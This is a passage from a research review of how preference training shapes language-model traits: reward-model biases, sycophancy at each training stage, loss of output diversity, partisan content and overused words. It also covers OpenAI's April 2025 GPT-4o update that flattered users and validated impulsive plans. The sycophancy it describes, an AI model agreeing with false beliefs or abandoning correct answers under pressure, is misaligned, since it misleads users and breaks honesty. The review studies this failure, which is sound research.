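Several features of the design make the exact share uncertain. The two instructions may also have changed the tone and length of the answers, and the experiment didn't control for either. The theorem concerns the answers the reference policy would give unprompted, and instructed answers may differ from those. With 64 answers of each kind, the standard error of the gap is about 0.18 standard deviations of the reward, so the sign of a tilt near zero is partly due to chance, which moves the measured share towards 50 per cent. Some prompts also contain no false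 belief, such as one in which the user suggests blue as a favourite colour.

In a second experiment, Shapira and colleagues tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by the sign of the measured tilt and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive tilt and fell on those with a negative one. Some agreement between the tilt and the effect of selection was expected, because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers. The result mainly shows that the tilt measured on instructed answers also holds for another model's natural ones.

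They also found that a version of the Llama model was more sycophantic after PPO training than before it. This doesn't follow from the measured tilts alone, since most were negative. The positive tilts may have been larger, or may have occurred on prompts where the starting model's answers varied more. The PPO model came from an existing open-source pair, so its training reward may also have differed from the three they measured.

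### Training that stops short of the optimum

The covariance theorem assumes that training reaches π_β exactly. For a tabular policy under the plain policy gradient without a penalty, the trait instead changes at the rate

d E[g]/dt = Cov_π(g, π(y) · (r(y) − r̄))

where r̄ is the current average reward. The factor π(y), which slows the learning of rare answers, can also reverse the early direction of change. Suppose one agreeing answer has a probability of 0.3 and a reward of 1, twenty others have probabilities of 0.01 and rewards of −2, and fifty corrections have probabilities of 0.01 and rewards of 0.5. The tilt is −0.7, so weak KL-regularised optimisation would reduce agreement. The policy gradient at first increases it, because the common agreeing answer outweighs the rare ones.

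Razin and colleagues showed that training may also hardly change the model when the learned reward barely varies across its answers. In that case, the sign of the tilt is a poor guide to the model that developers release.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide evidence from actual training. They selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make an automated judge favour sycophantic answers. For each value, they wrote one grading rubric that emphasised it and one that emphasised its opposite. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B for 1,000 steps under each rubric with GRPO and measured how often the model agreed when it should have corrected the user. The gap between the two rubrics, averaged over the values, grew throughout training:

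| Training steps | Gap in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 points |
| 250 | 1.07 points |
| 500 | 1.66 points |
| 1,000 | 2.95 points |

By step 250, the gap was positive for all 20 values that the researchers had selected for the reward's leaning, but its sign varied across 20 randomly chosen values. At least for the selected values, the direction therefore followed the reward's leaning long before training could have reached an optimum. The effect was modest, with final rates of 39.9 and 36.9 per cent, and the experiment covered only one small model.

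The covariance theorem takes the preferences as given, so it applies equally to human and automated feedback. Shapira and colleagues regard sycophancy as a feature of human preferences, and see this as a reason to consider feedback from explicit rules or other models as a remedy. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, however, the judge was a language model, and the rubric for supportiveness, which another language model wrote without any mention of sycophancy, rewarded answers that "validate their views".

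## Measurements of bias in annotators and reward models

A learned reward can favour a trait because people like it, because the network used to build the reward model was already biased towards it, or because it happened to accompany good answers in the sampled pairs. The reward tilt that Shapira and colleagues measured on 30 to 40 per cent of their prompts could have any of these causes. Other studies hold one or more of the causes fixed, and their results suggest that the main cause differs from trait to trait.

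### Preference for agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and how well they matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted the human choice for 71.3 per cent of the pairs held back for testing, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

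With the other features held constant, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred. Fine-tuning can amplify a 6-point effect so that, at β = 0.1, a 56 per cent preference for agreement raises the share of agreeing answers at the optimum from 50 to 92 per cent.

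The regression controls only for the features that GPT-4 labelled. If answers that match the user's views are also better in some way those features don't cover, the estimate includes that advantage.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowd workers two answers to each, one that corrected the user and explained why, and one that agreed persuasively. Five workers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Some workers may have believed the false argument rather than preferred agreement for its own sake. Better-informed annotators would make fewer such mistakes but might still favour agreement.

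The preference model used to train Claude 2 had the same weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing answer above the explained correction 45 per cent of the time. Sharma and colleagues also used it to pick the best of 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, it picked a truthful answer only about 25 per cent of the time, while a perfect judge would have found one about 75 per cent of the time.

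Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators might favour agreement because they find it more supportive or because they share the user's mistaken belief. They conjecture that, if shared beliefs matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who writes the prompt also labels the answers. Researchers could test this by having prompt writers and independent annotators label the same pairs of answers.

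### Preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators favour text that is familiar and easy to process even when it is no better. They call this typicality bias and model it as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x)

apart from a noise term. Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, and a positive α means that likelier text earns more reward.

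The study estimated α from 6,874 HelpSteer pairs in which human raters had given both answers the same score for correctness. It tested whether the answer that a base model considered more likely tended to get the higher score for helpfulness. The estimates were 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival was rated more helpful about 59 per cent of the time. Using all 28,283 pairs and controlling for correctness gave lower estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

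*Verbalized Sampling* puts this reward into the formula for the optimum, which gives

π_β(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. A 70–30 split between two equally useful answers would become 99.7–0.3.

This calculation overstates the sharpening for longer answers. The estimates of α use the average log probability per token, but the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, the exponent should be 1 + α/(100β), or about 1.06, and the 70–30 split becomes only 71–29. The bias can still have a large effect when answers differ more in typicality. An answer one standard deviation more typical than another earns a reward about 0.35 higher, which multiplies its odds by 33 at β = 0.1.

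Even among answers matched on correctness, unlikely text may be clumsy or harder to follow, and raters could reasonably mark it down for that. In a wider check of 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 52 to 62 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. This check is weaker evidence of human taste because the pairs weren't matched on correctness and GPT-4 had labelled one of the datasets.

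### The state of the annotator

Annotators' preferences may also change with their working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that stress or distress during labelling could shift what people reward. In its model, the reward r(x, y | s) depends on the annotator's state s, and the reward model learns from the average over states:

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = E_s[σ(r(x, y | s) − r(x, y′ | s))]

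Suppose rested annotators choose a reassuring answer over a more informative one 45 per cent of the time, and strained annotators do so 60 per cent of the time. If each group supplies half the labels, annotators choose the reassuring answer in 52.5 per cent of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score it higher. As with one-sided label flips, collecting more labels from the same mix of annotators wouldn't correct this. Measuring agreement between annotators wouldn't reveal the shift if they all worked under the same conditions.

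The paper presents a hypothesis and an audit plan but does not measure the effect. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling. Workers who move from those tasks to ranking answers might carry the strain with them, or distressing material might appear in the ranking task itself. Public preference datasets usually lack the records needed to test this, such as workload, breaks and what each annotator saw earlier.

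### Traits that accompany quality

A reward model can learn to favour a trait that nobody values. Suppose half of the sampled answers are good, and people choose a good answer over a bad one 90 per cent of the time. Headings appear in 80 per cent of the good answers and 20 per cent of the bad ones, but people don't care about headings. When only one of two answers has headings, people choose the one with headings 74 per cent of the time, because it is usually the better answer.

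A reward model that recognises quality gives headings no credit. One that detects headings but can't judge quality gives them a reward lead of 1.05. At β = 0.1 the two rewards have very different optima:

| Policy | Answers with headings | Good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 50% |
| Optimum when the reward tracks quality | 80% | Over 99.9% |
| Optimum when the reward tracks headings | Over 99.9% | 80% |

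This is an example of confounding. Even the correct reward has a positive tilt towards headings and makes them more common, so a positive tilt doesn't prove that the reward model rewards the headings themselves. Researchers can test whether it does by scoring answers that differ only in their headings. More training data helps the reward model distinguish headings from quality only if it includes enough good answers without headings and bad answers with them.

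Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that preference training can greatly amplify an unwanted trait when the better of a model's own answers tend to show it.

### Length, format and expressed confidence

Length is a likely confounder because longer answers often contain more information. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) found that humans tended to choose the longer answers in Anthropic's comparisons. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), 31.3 per cent of annotators' written reasons for their choices on general prompts mentioned verbosity, as did 38.0 per cent on coding prompts. These figures don't show whether the annotators wanted more text or less.

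Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to isolate five traits: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each trait, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to strengthen the trait, then rewrote the results to remove it, so that both versions had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice served as the human preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared these choices with the scores of four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork collection of comparisons, and with the judgments of three commercial language models.

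The reward models scored the wordier version higher in 60.1 per cent of pairs and the list version higher in 89.5 per cent. People liked lists about as much as the reward models did, so human taste may explain the preference for lists, but it can't explain the preference for jargon and vagueness, where the reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs. Averaged across the five traits, the correlation between having more of a trait and being chosen was −0.12 for humans and +0.36 for the reward models.

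The training data offers a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection, when only one answer had a list, annotators chose it 65.5 per cent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 per cent. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models turn such small imbalances into stronger preferences. However, they averaged their results over reward models built on Llama and Gemma, so the experiment doesn't separate the influence of the data from that of the pretrained networks.

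Retraining on pairs in which the rejected answer had more of the trait reduced disagreement with people by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. Suitable comparisons can therefore reduce a bias, whether or not comparisons caused it.

The results for flattery seem to conflict with those of Sharma and colleagues. People chose the flattering version only about half the time, and the reward models did much the same, while the commercial language models chose it about 75 to 85 per cent of the time. But with 100 pairs, the human figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the result doesn't rule out a 56 per cent preference for agreement. The rewritten answers also praised the user effusively, and people who like having their beliefs confirmed may still dislike effusive praise.

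There is less evidence on expressed confidence. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) hypothesises that people are more likely to believe a statement presented confidently as fact, and that complex language makes a writer seem more knowledgeable. If so, correctness scores are biased, and two answers with the same score may not be equally correct. This would also affect the matched pairs in *Verbalized Sampling*. A direct test would present the same true and false claims in both tentative and confident wording, so that only tone could cause differences in the ratings.

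### Features that rewards track

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) measured what a reward model learned from Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers by comparing two versions of the model. The open-source project OpenAssistant had trained the first version on other comparison data and the second on that data plus Anthropic's. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label the answers in 160,800 of Anthropic's pairs for 19 features, then regressed each version's scores on these labels, with a separate constant for each prompt.

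With the other features held constant, the first version scored harmless answers 0.85 lower than harmful ones, while the second scored them 2.09 higher. The reward for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training on this dataset therefore reversed the bias against harmless answers and reduced the bias toward eloquent ones. The remaining reward for eloquence could reflect the annotators' taste, the earlier training or some other quality that eloquent answers tend to have. The regression can't distinguish these explanations.

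The second version of the reward model still scored the rejected answer higher in 26 per cent of pairs, including 8 per cent that the first version had ranked correctly. Some of the human labels were probably mistaken or close calls, so not all of these disagreements are errors by the reward model. GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched the human choice in 86 per cent of the pairs that both versions ranked correctly, but in only 34 per cent of those that both ranked incorrectly.

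### Values inherited from the pretrained network

A reward model copied from a language model may have leanings before it learns from any comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied these leanings with exhaustive token search, which scores every token in the vocabulary as a complete answer to a prompt and so finds the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers without sampling. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a reward model based on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest. One based on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

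Christian and colleagues then compared ten leading open reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama. They used 54 prompts, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and word lists that psychologists had compiled. The lists covered agency words, which concern individual goals (such as "success" and "ability"), and communion words, which concern relationships (such as "love" and "family").

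On the prompts about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed on the prompts about the worst thing, so the models don't just score certain words higher whatever the question. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. In both families, communion words outnumbered agency words among the ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models and 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama-based ones.

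A second word list, covering five moral themes, gave less consistent results. The Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher on both kinds of prompt, so those differences may have little to do with values.

The underlying language models had the same split between agency and communion, both before and after instruction tuning. Christian and colleagues also used the formula behind DPO to treat Llama as if it resulted from preference training on Gemma. The implied reward of a token is then log(π_Llama/π_Gemma), up to scale and an added constant. They weighted this by the token's average probability under the two models, because otherwise tokens that neither model would ever produce can get extreme scores. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

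### Retraining with the data held fixed

To separate the effect of the base network from that of the data, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings for both. The comparisons came from Skywork, which has about 77,000, and from subsets of Unified Feedback containing 13,000 to 106,000. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and scored the vocabulary again.

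With the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", while the Llama-based one raised its scores for communion words such as "families". The choice of collection made little difference, but the number of comparisons mattered. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons.

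Other cases suggest that this number isn't a general threshold. A reward model based on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and the gap between it and the other two models remained after 106,000 comparisons. Two reward models from other researchers, based on Llama and Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000. Those researchers used a method that preserves more of the original language model, which may explain why the difference lasted.

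The retraining experiments show that the pretrained network can affect the reward even when the comparisons are the same. The effect may be smaller for ordinary answers. Preference datasets consist mostly of longer texts, so they give a reward model little information about one-word answers, and the pretrained network may have more influence on those scores. Christian and colleagues note that earlier searches for high-scoring answers of several tokens found similar patterns. They also trained small adapters instead of all the weights, which may have preserved more of the pretrained network's biases.

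If the policy and the reward model start from the same network, a bias inherited from that network can affect the optimum through both the reference policy and the reward. Suppose the reference policy gives "Love" a probability of 60 per cent and "Freedom" 40 per cent, and the reward model's inherited bias makes it score "Love" 0.2 higher. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.1, the optimal policy chooses "Love" 92 per cent of the time. A larger β would reduce the effect of the reward but keep the policy closer to a reference with the same bias.

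### Telling the sources apart

The evidence that a bias comes from human taste is strongest for lists, because people and reward models preferred them at similar rates in pairs written to differ only in format. For agreement, the regression and the misconception experiment both suggest that the bias comes from annotators, but mistaken beliefs and unmeasured qualities could account for part of the effect. Reward models favored jargon and vagueness much more than people did, so these biases must come largely from the pretrained network or from confounded training pairs. The differences in agency and communion between Llama- and Gemma-based models clearly came from the pretrained networks.

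Comparing two networks can't reveal a bias they share. Llama and Gemma both learned to predict human text, so reward models built on either might favour typical wording even if annotators didn't. *Verbalized Sampling* avoids this problem by using human ratings, but it doesn't measure how much typicality bias a reward model adds beyond any in those ratings.

A narrow range of answers is also weak evidence of typicality bias. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) prove that supervised fine-tuning on a limited sample can make a model's answers either less or more varied than those of the people it imitates. In their experiments, training on more examples brought the variety closer to the human level, whether it had been too low or too high.

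The source of a tilt determines what developers can do about it:

| Source | Effect of more comparisons of the same kind | Change that addresses the source |
|---|---|---|
| Human taste | The reward model learns the tilt more precisely | Different instructions or annotators, or a penalty on the trait |
| Pretrained network | The tilt often shrinks, but may persist | A different starting network |
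| Confounded pairs | The tilt persists if the trait and quality always occur together | Pairs in which the trait and quality differ |

An experiment could separate the three sources of bias by training several networks on the same pairs, with labels from different groups of annotators, and then repeating the training on pairs in which the trait isn't correlated with quality. None of these studies varied all three sources together, so their estimates can't be added up to give each source's share of the bias.

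## Comparisons of language models before and after preference training

Finding bias in a reward model doesn't prove that the trained policy changed, so researchers also measure models at successive stages of training. They can do this when developers release a checkpoint after each stage, as they did for the open model families OLMo, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. In these families, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first, then DPO or a similar method, and, for OLMo and Tülu 3, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The theorems cover only training after SFT, whereas comparing a pretrained base model with the final model also captures the effect of SFT.

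### Sycophancy at each stage

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy benchmarks on every major checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. They conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy. In all nine comparisons, the SFT model's sycophancy score was already at least 92 per cent of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

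Comparing scores in this way can hide a substantial effect. On the opinion benchmark, the user states a view and the model chooses between two positions, so a model that ignored the user would score about 50 per cent. Tülu 3 scored 72.1 per cent as a base model, 84.8 after SFT and 92.0 after DPO, so its odds of agreeing with the user roughly doubled at each stage. For OLMo 3, the largest increase, from 81.8 to 93.5 per cent, came in the final stage, which uses verifiable rewards instead of preferences.

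Two other studies measured how often models abandon a correct answer when the user objects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study had answered correctly. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages. The table shows the change from SFT to DPO.

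| Study | User's objection | OLMo | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Rebuttals that escalate to citations | OLMo 3: 60.5% to 63.8% | 50.9% to 45.1% |
| Blank and colleagues | Eleven challenges of varying force | OLMo 3: 12% to 32% | Slight fall |
| Yao and colleagues | "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" | OLMo 2: rise | Fall |

The studies found changes in the same direction for each model family, but the sizes differed. For OLMo 3, the increase is 3 points in one study and 20 in another. In Yang and colleagues' study, rebuttals already led the SFT model to change most of its correct answers, which left less room for an increase. Their questions also came from mathematics and medicine, and a language model judged the free-form answers.

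The results for base models differ more. Yang and colleagues found that base models abandoned correct answers more often than any later checkpoint they tabulated, whereas Yao and colleagues found that base models mostly kept them. The objection Yao and colleagues gave the models included neither a reason nor an alternative answer, so it tested compliance more than persuasion. Every post-trained model in their study gave in to the objection more often than its base model did at the same level of certainty.

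Yao and colleagues also explain why a model that changes its answers less often isn't always less influenced by suggestions. They measure a model's lead, the log odds of its own answer against the suggested one, and the push, which is how much a suggestion reduces that lead. Suppose a base model gives the right answer 60 per cent probability and a wrong one 20 per cent. Its lead is 1.1, so a push of 1.5 makes the wrong answer more likely than the right one. A post-trained model with probabilities of 97 and 1 per cent has a lead of 4.6 and keeps its answer after a push of 3, although the suggestion reduced its lead by twice as much. In their experiments, post-training made the lead about two to twenty times as large.

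Base models already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. Across ten such comparisons, base and released models showed the same ordering in 196 of 200 cases. Deference to a claim in the prompt therefore seems to begin in pretraining, while giving in to an unsupported objection appears mainly in post-training.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) covers 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict on a moral question themselves, so every checkpoint had to defend the same answer. The tendency to yield was usually present before post-training. In OLMo 3, it rose sharply during a late phase of pretraining, when developers added instruction data. Between the base and released models, it typically rose or fell by 0.11 on a scale of flip probabilities.

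Preference training changes which questions a model yields on under pressure more than it changes the average rate of yielding. Huang and Cai predicted which questions the released Tülu 3 8B would yield on, using answers given without pressure. Adding the yielding pattern of the model's own preference-stage checkpoint removed 85 per cent of the remaining error, while adding that of a model trained from the same base by another route removed only 19 per cent. This fits the covariance theorem, which applies to each prompt separately.

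### A rise in sycophancy without a preference for agreement

Shapira and colleagues' explanation is that comparisons favouring agreement teach the model to agree, and OLMo 3's preference data allow a direct test of this. Blank and colleagues had a language model score agreement in all the preference pairs. Chosen answers agreed with the user 5.9 per cent of the time and rejected ones 6.4 per cent. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was chosen 10.6 per cent of the time. These figures suggest that DPO should reduce agreement with false beliefs, but after DPO the model was more likely to abandon correct answers.

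The theorem is correct, but the tilt was measured on different prompts. Only 4 per cent of the data consists of multi-turn conversations, and only 11 examples contain a factual correction by the user. The data therefore contain almost no direct examples of how to respond to an objection, so the model has to generalise from other prompts.

Blank and colleagues found a better predictor in the models that wrote the answers. For about half of the pairs, the developers used Qwen3-32B for every chosen answer and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B for every rejected one. The larger model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often. If model C writes the chosen answers and model R the rejected ones, Bayes' rule gives

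P(y is the chosen answer) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r(y) = log(p_C(y)/p_R(y))

When one model, C, writes the chosen answers and another, R, writes the rejected ones, the preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model whose reward is the log ratio of the two models' probabilities. DPO therefore learns to favour whatever C writes more often than R, including habits that nobody selected for. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers. The log ratio of the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76 per cent of the variation in the trained models' rates. Training on the original Qwen pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35 per cent, and swapping the chosen and rejected answers reduced it to 0.6 per cent.

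This nearly predicts the direction of the change in advance, because researchers can measure both writers before training, but it doesn't predict the size. If the log-ratio reward held exactly on prompts that contain an objection, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would almost always produce a response that concedes.

Blank and colleagues' swapped labels also weaken one of Yang and colleagues' arguments. Yang and colleagues found that SFT and preference data activate an internal "sycophancy direction" to a similar degree on average, and that models see 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples. But DPO learns from the difference between two answers, so the average activation and the number of examples are weak evidence about its effect. Blank and colleagues got both of their results from the same texts by swapping the labels. Yang and colleagues did measure the difference between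 chosen and rejected answers. It was positive in all three model families, although preference training made two of them less likely to give in to rebuttals.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of increased sycophancy came from an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more flattering and more inclined to validate users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the effect and began restoring the previous version the next day. It published two accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

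In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. In the second, it explained that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect.

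OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy and released the update. The A/B tests were poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because users who enjoy agreement would rate a sycophantic model highly.

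This account is consistent with the covariance theorem, because when developers add two rewards together, their tilts add too. Suppose agreement lowers the primary reward by 0.2 and raises the user-rating reward by 0.5. With weights of 80 and 20 per cent, the combined difference is −0.06. With weights of 60 and 40 per cent, it is +0.08, so changing the weights alone reverses the sign. If half of the reference policy's answers agree, these differences lead to agreement rates of 35 and 69 per cent at β = 0.1. OpenAI didn't publish the tilts or the weights, so outsiders can't check whether this happened.

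The episode also can't show which change was responsible. The three named changes alone allow eight combinations, and the public saw only the old model and the updated one. Restoring the old model reversed every change at once, so it is evidence that the update as a whole was responsible, but not that the ratings in particular were. To isolate the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have had to train otherwise identical models with and without them, and repeat the comparison with and without the other changes in case they interact.

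### Where variety disappears

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of OLMo 3 7B trained from the same base model. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and used text embeddings to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

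| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Think version learned from the reasoning of two related teacher models, whereas the Instruct version's SFT data came from more sources. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think version's narrow data removed most of its diversity before DPO began. The Instruct version started from the Think version's SFT checkpoint and regained some of the lost diversity, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Versions trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93 per cent of its diversity but were much less accurate.

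Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10 per cent of the drop remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but 83 per cent remained on IFEval, which tests whether models follow formatting instructions. Variety of wording and variety of meaning can also change in opposite directions. The Think version's stories used more varied word sequences than the base model's but were much more alike in meaning.

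Studies that measure other kinds of variety differ on which stage of training reduces it. *The One-Word Census* (2026) measured the distance between a model's short answers and those of other models. For OLMo 3.1 32B, this distance fell from 5.88 bits in the base model to 2.44 after SFT and 2.18 after DPO, so most of the drop occurred during SFT. By contrast, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites work by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it.

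Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to answer at random with specified probabilities. When asked to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, GPT-4o gave A in all 200 calls, yet it could describe the correct proportions in a single reply. They measured error by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to match the target. Always giving A in the 70–30 task gives a distance of 0.30. Across five such tasks, the average distance was 0.52 for sampled answers and 0.03 for descriptions.

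In OLMo 2, the sampling error grew from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. DPO added about as much error as SFT. But the error can also grow without preference training, since Jang and colleagues also found a rise from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral 7B, whose developers describe its post-training as SFT without RLHF.

A model that is less varied than its base model isn't always less varied than people. Skobelev and colleagues compared survey answers and programs from four small instruction-tuned models with those from people. They divided the average similarity between two model answers by the average similarity between two human answers, so a ratio above 1 means the model is less varied. On the surveys, three models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming tasks, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model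 wrote more varied programs than people. The study didn't compare these post-trained models with their own earlier checkpoints.

The theory of concentration at the optimum predicted the direction of the DPO losses, given a weak penalty and unequal rewards. It does not cover the losses during SFT, which were the largest in both OLMo 3 versions. The small loss at DPO in the Think version fits the covariance formula, because there is little to select among when a policy's answers hardly vary. However, that explanation came after the measurement, and the slight recovery during reinforcement learning is contrary to the general expectation of collapse.

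### Partisan content

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 84 unfinished sentences, many of them about politics. The base model often continued in a partisan voice, sometimes left-wing and sometimes right-wing, while the Instruct model gave balanced summaries. Meta's post-training combined SFT, selection of sampled answers and DPO over several rounds, so this change can't be attributed to preferences alone.

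Tam also measured the models' internal activations along a direction that separates tweets by Republican and Democratic members of Congress. The scores spanned a range of 1.75 in the base model and 0.40 in the Instruct model. The direction came from the Instruct model, so it may not measure partisanship in the same way in the base model. The Instruct scores were slightly Republican on average, but most of this offset was a constant introduced by the tweets used in the analysis, and much of the rest reflected a formal style.

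To test whether partisan features still affected the text, Tam strengthened individual features. This made the base model's political text more partisan, but the Instruct model's text stayed balanced. Tam concludes that training disconnected partisan structure from the output without removing it. The disconnection isn't complete, because earlier work had made the Instruct model partisan by changing activations along the whole direction. At the same nominal strength, this moved the partisan score about eight times as far as strengthening the most effective single feature, so the Instruct model may only need a larger change.

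No theorem predicted this shift towards balance, because nobody had measured how the reward varied with balance. The formula for the optimum is consistent with partisan text remaining recoverable, since a finite reward can make an answer very rare but cannot reduce its probability to zero. The formula does not describe internal activations.

### Overused words and longer answers

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 scientific abstracts. The verb "underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the base model's text and 124.9 times in the Instruct model's. Of the 814 words that the Instruct model used significantly more than the base model, 813 were also more common in its text than in the real abstracts.

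Juzek and Ward then showed people pairs of abstracts in which one version contained more of the words that the trained model overused. In the 4,039 ratings left after exclusions, people preferred that version 52.4 per cent of the time. With this preference, one round of optimisation at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of that version by 2.6, which is too little to explain a 29-fold increase in "underscore", even if the whole preference were due to that word. Four rounds could explain it if each used the previous model as its reference. The theory can therefore accommodate the increase, but Juzek and Ward chose the words after seeing which ones the trained model overused.

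These comparisons rest on the assumption that instruction tuning isn't known to cause word overuse, but evidence from individual training stages gives reason to doubt this. In *The One-Word Census*, the OLMo 3.1 32B base model never answered "serendipity" when asked to pick a word. After SFT it did so 14 per cent of the time, and DPO halved that rate. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found that habits Tülu 3 had learned from its SFT data sometimes grew and sometimes shrank in later stages, but found no simple rule that predicted which would happen.

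Two further cases don't fit a simple preference for familiar text. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) examined why models keep writing stories about characters such as Elias, a lighthouse keeper. Only 3.8 per cent of the stories in OLMo 3's post-training data contained the words typical of these stories, and the name is also rare in literature and on the web. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted a Mandarin construction equivalent to "not X but Y". Commercial models used it 2.38 to 8.68 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 for people, but ten of twelve open base, SFT and DPO checkpoints stayed below 0.5. SFT and DPO thus don't produce this habit in every model, and the commercial models have no public checkpoints that would show at which stage of training it began.

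In Tsai and colleagues' experiments with Direct Nash Optimization, described earlier, the average answer became longer in both a Llama and a Mistral model over three rounds of preference training. This increase would be expected if the reward model scored wordier text higher, but a proper test would measure, before training begins, how much higher the reward in use scores such text.

### Confidence and calibration

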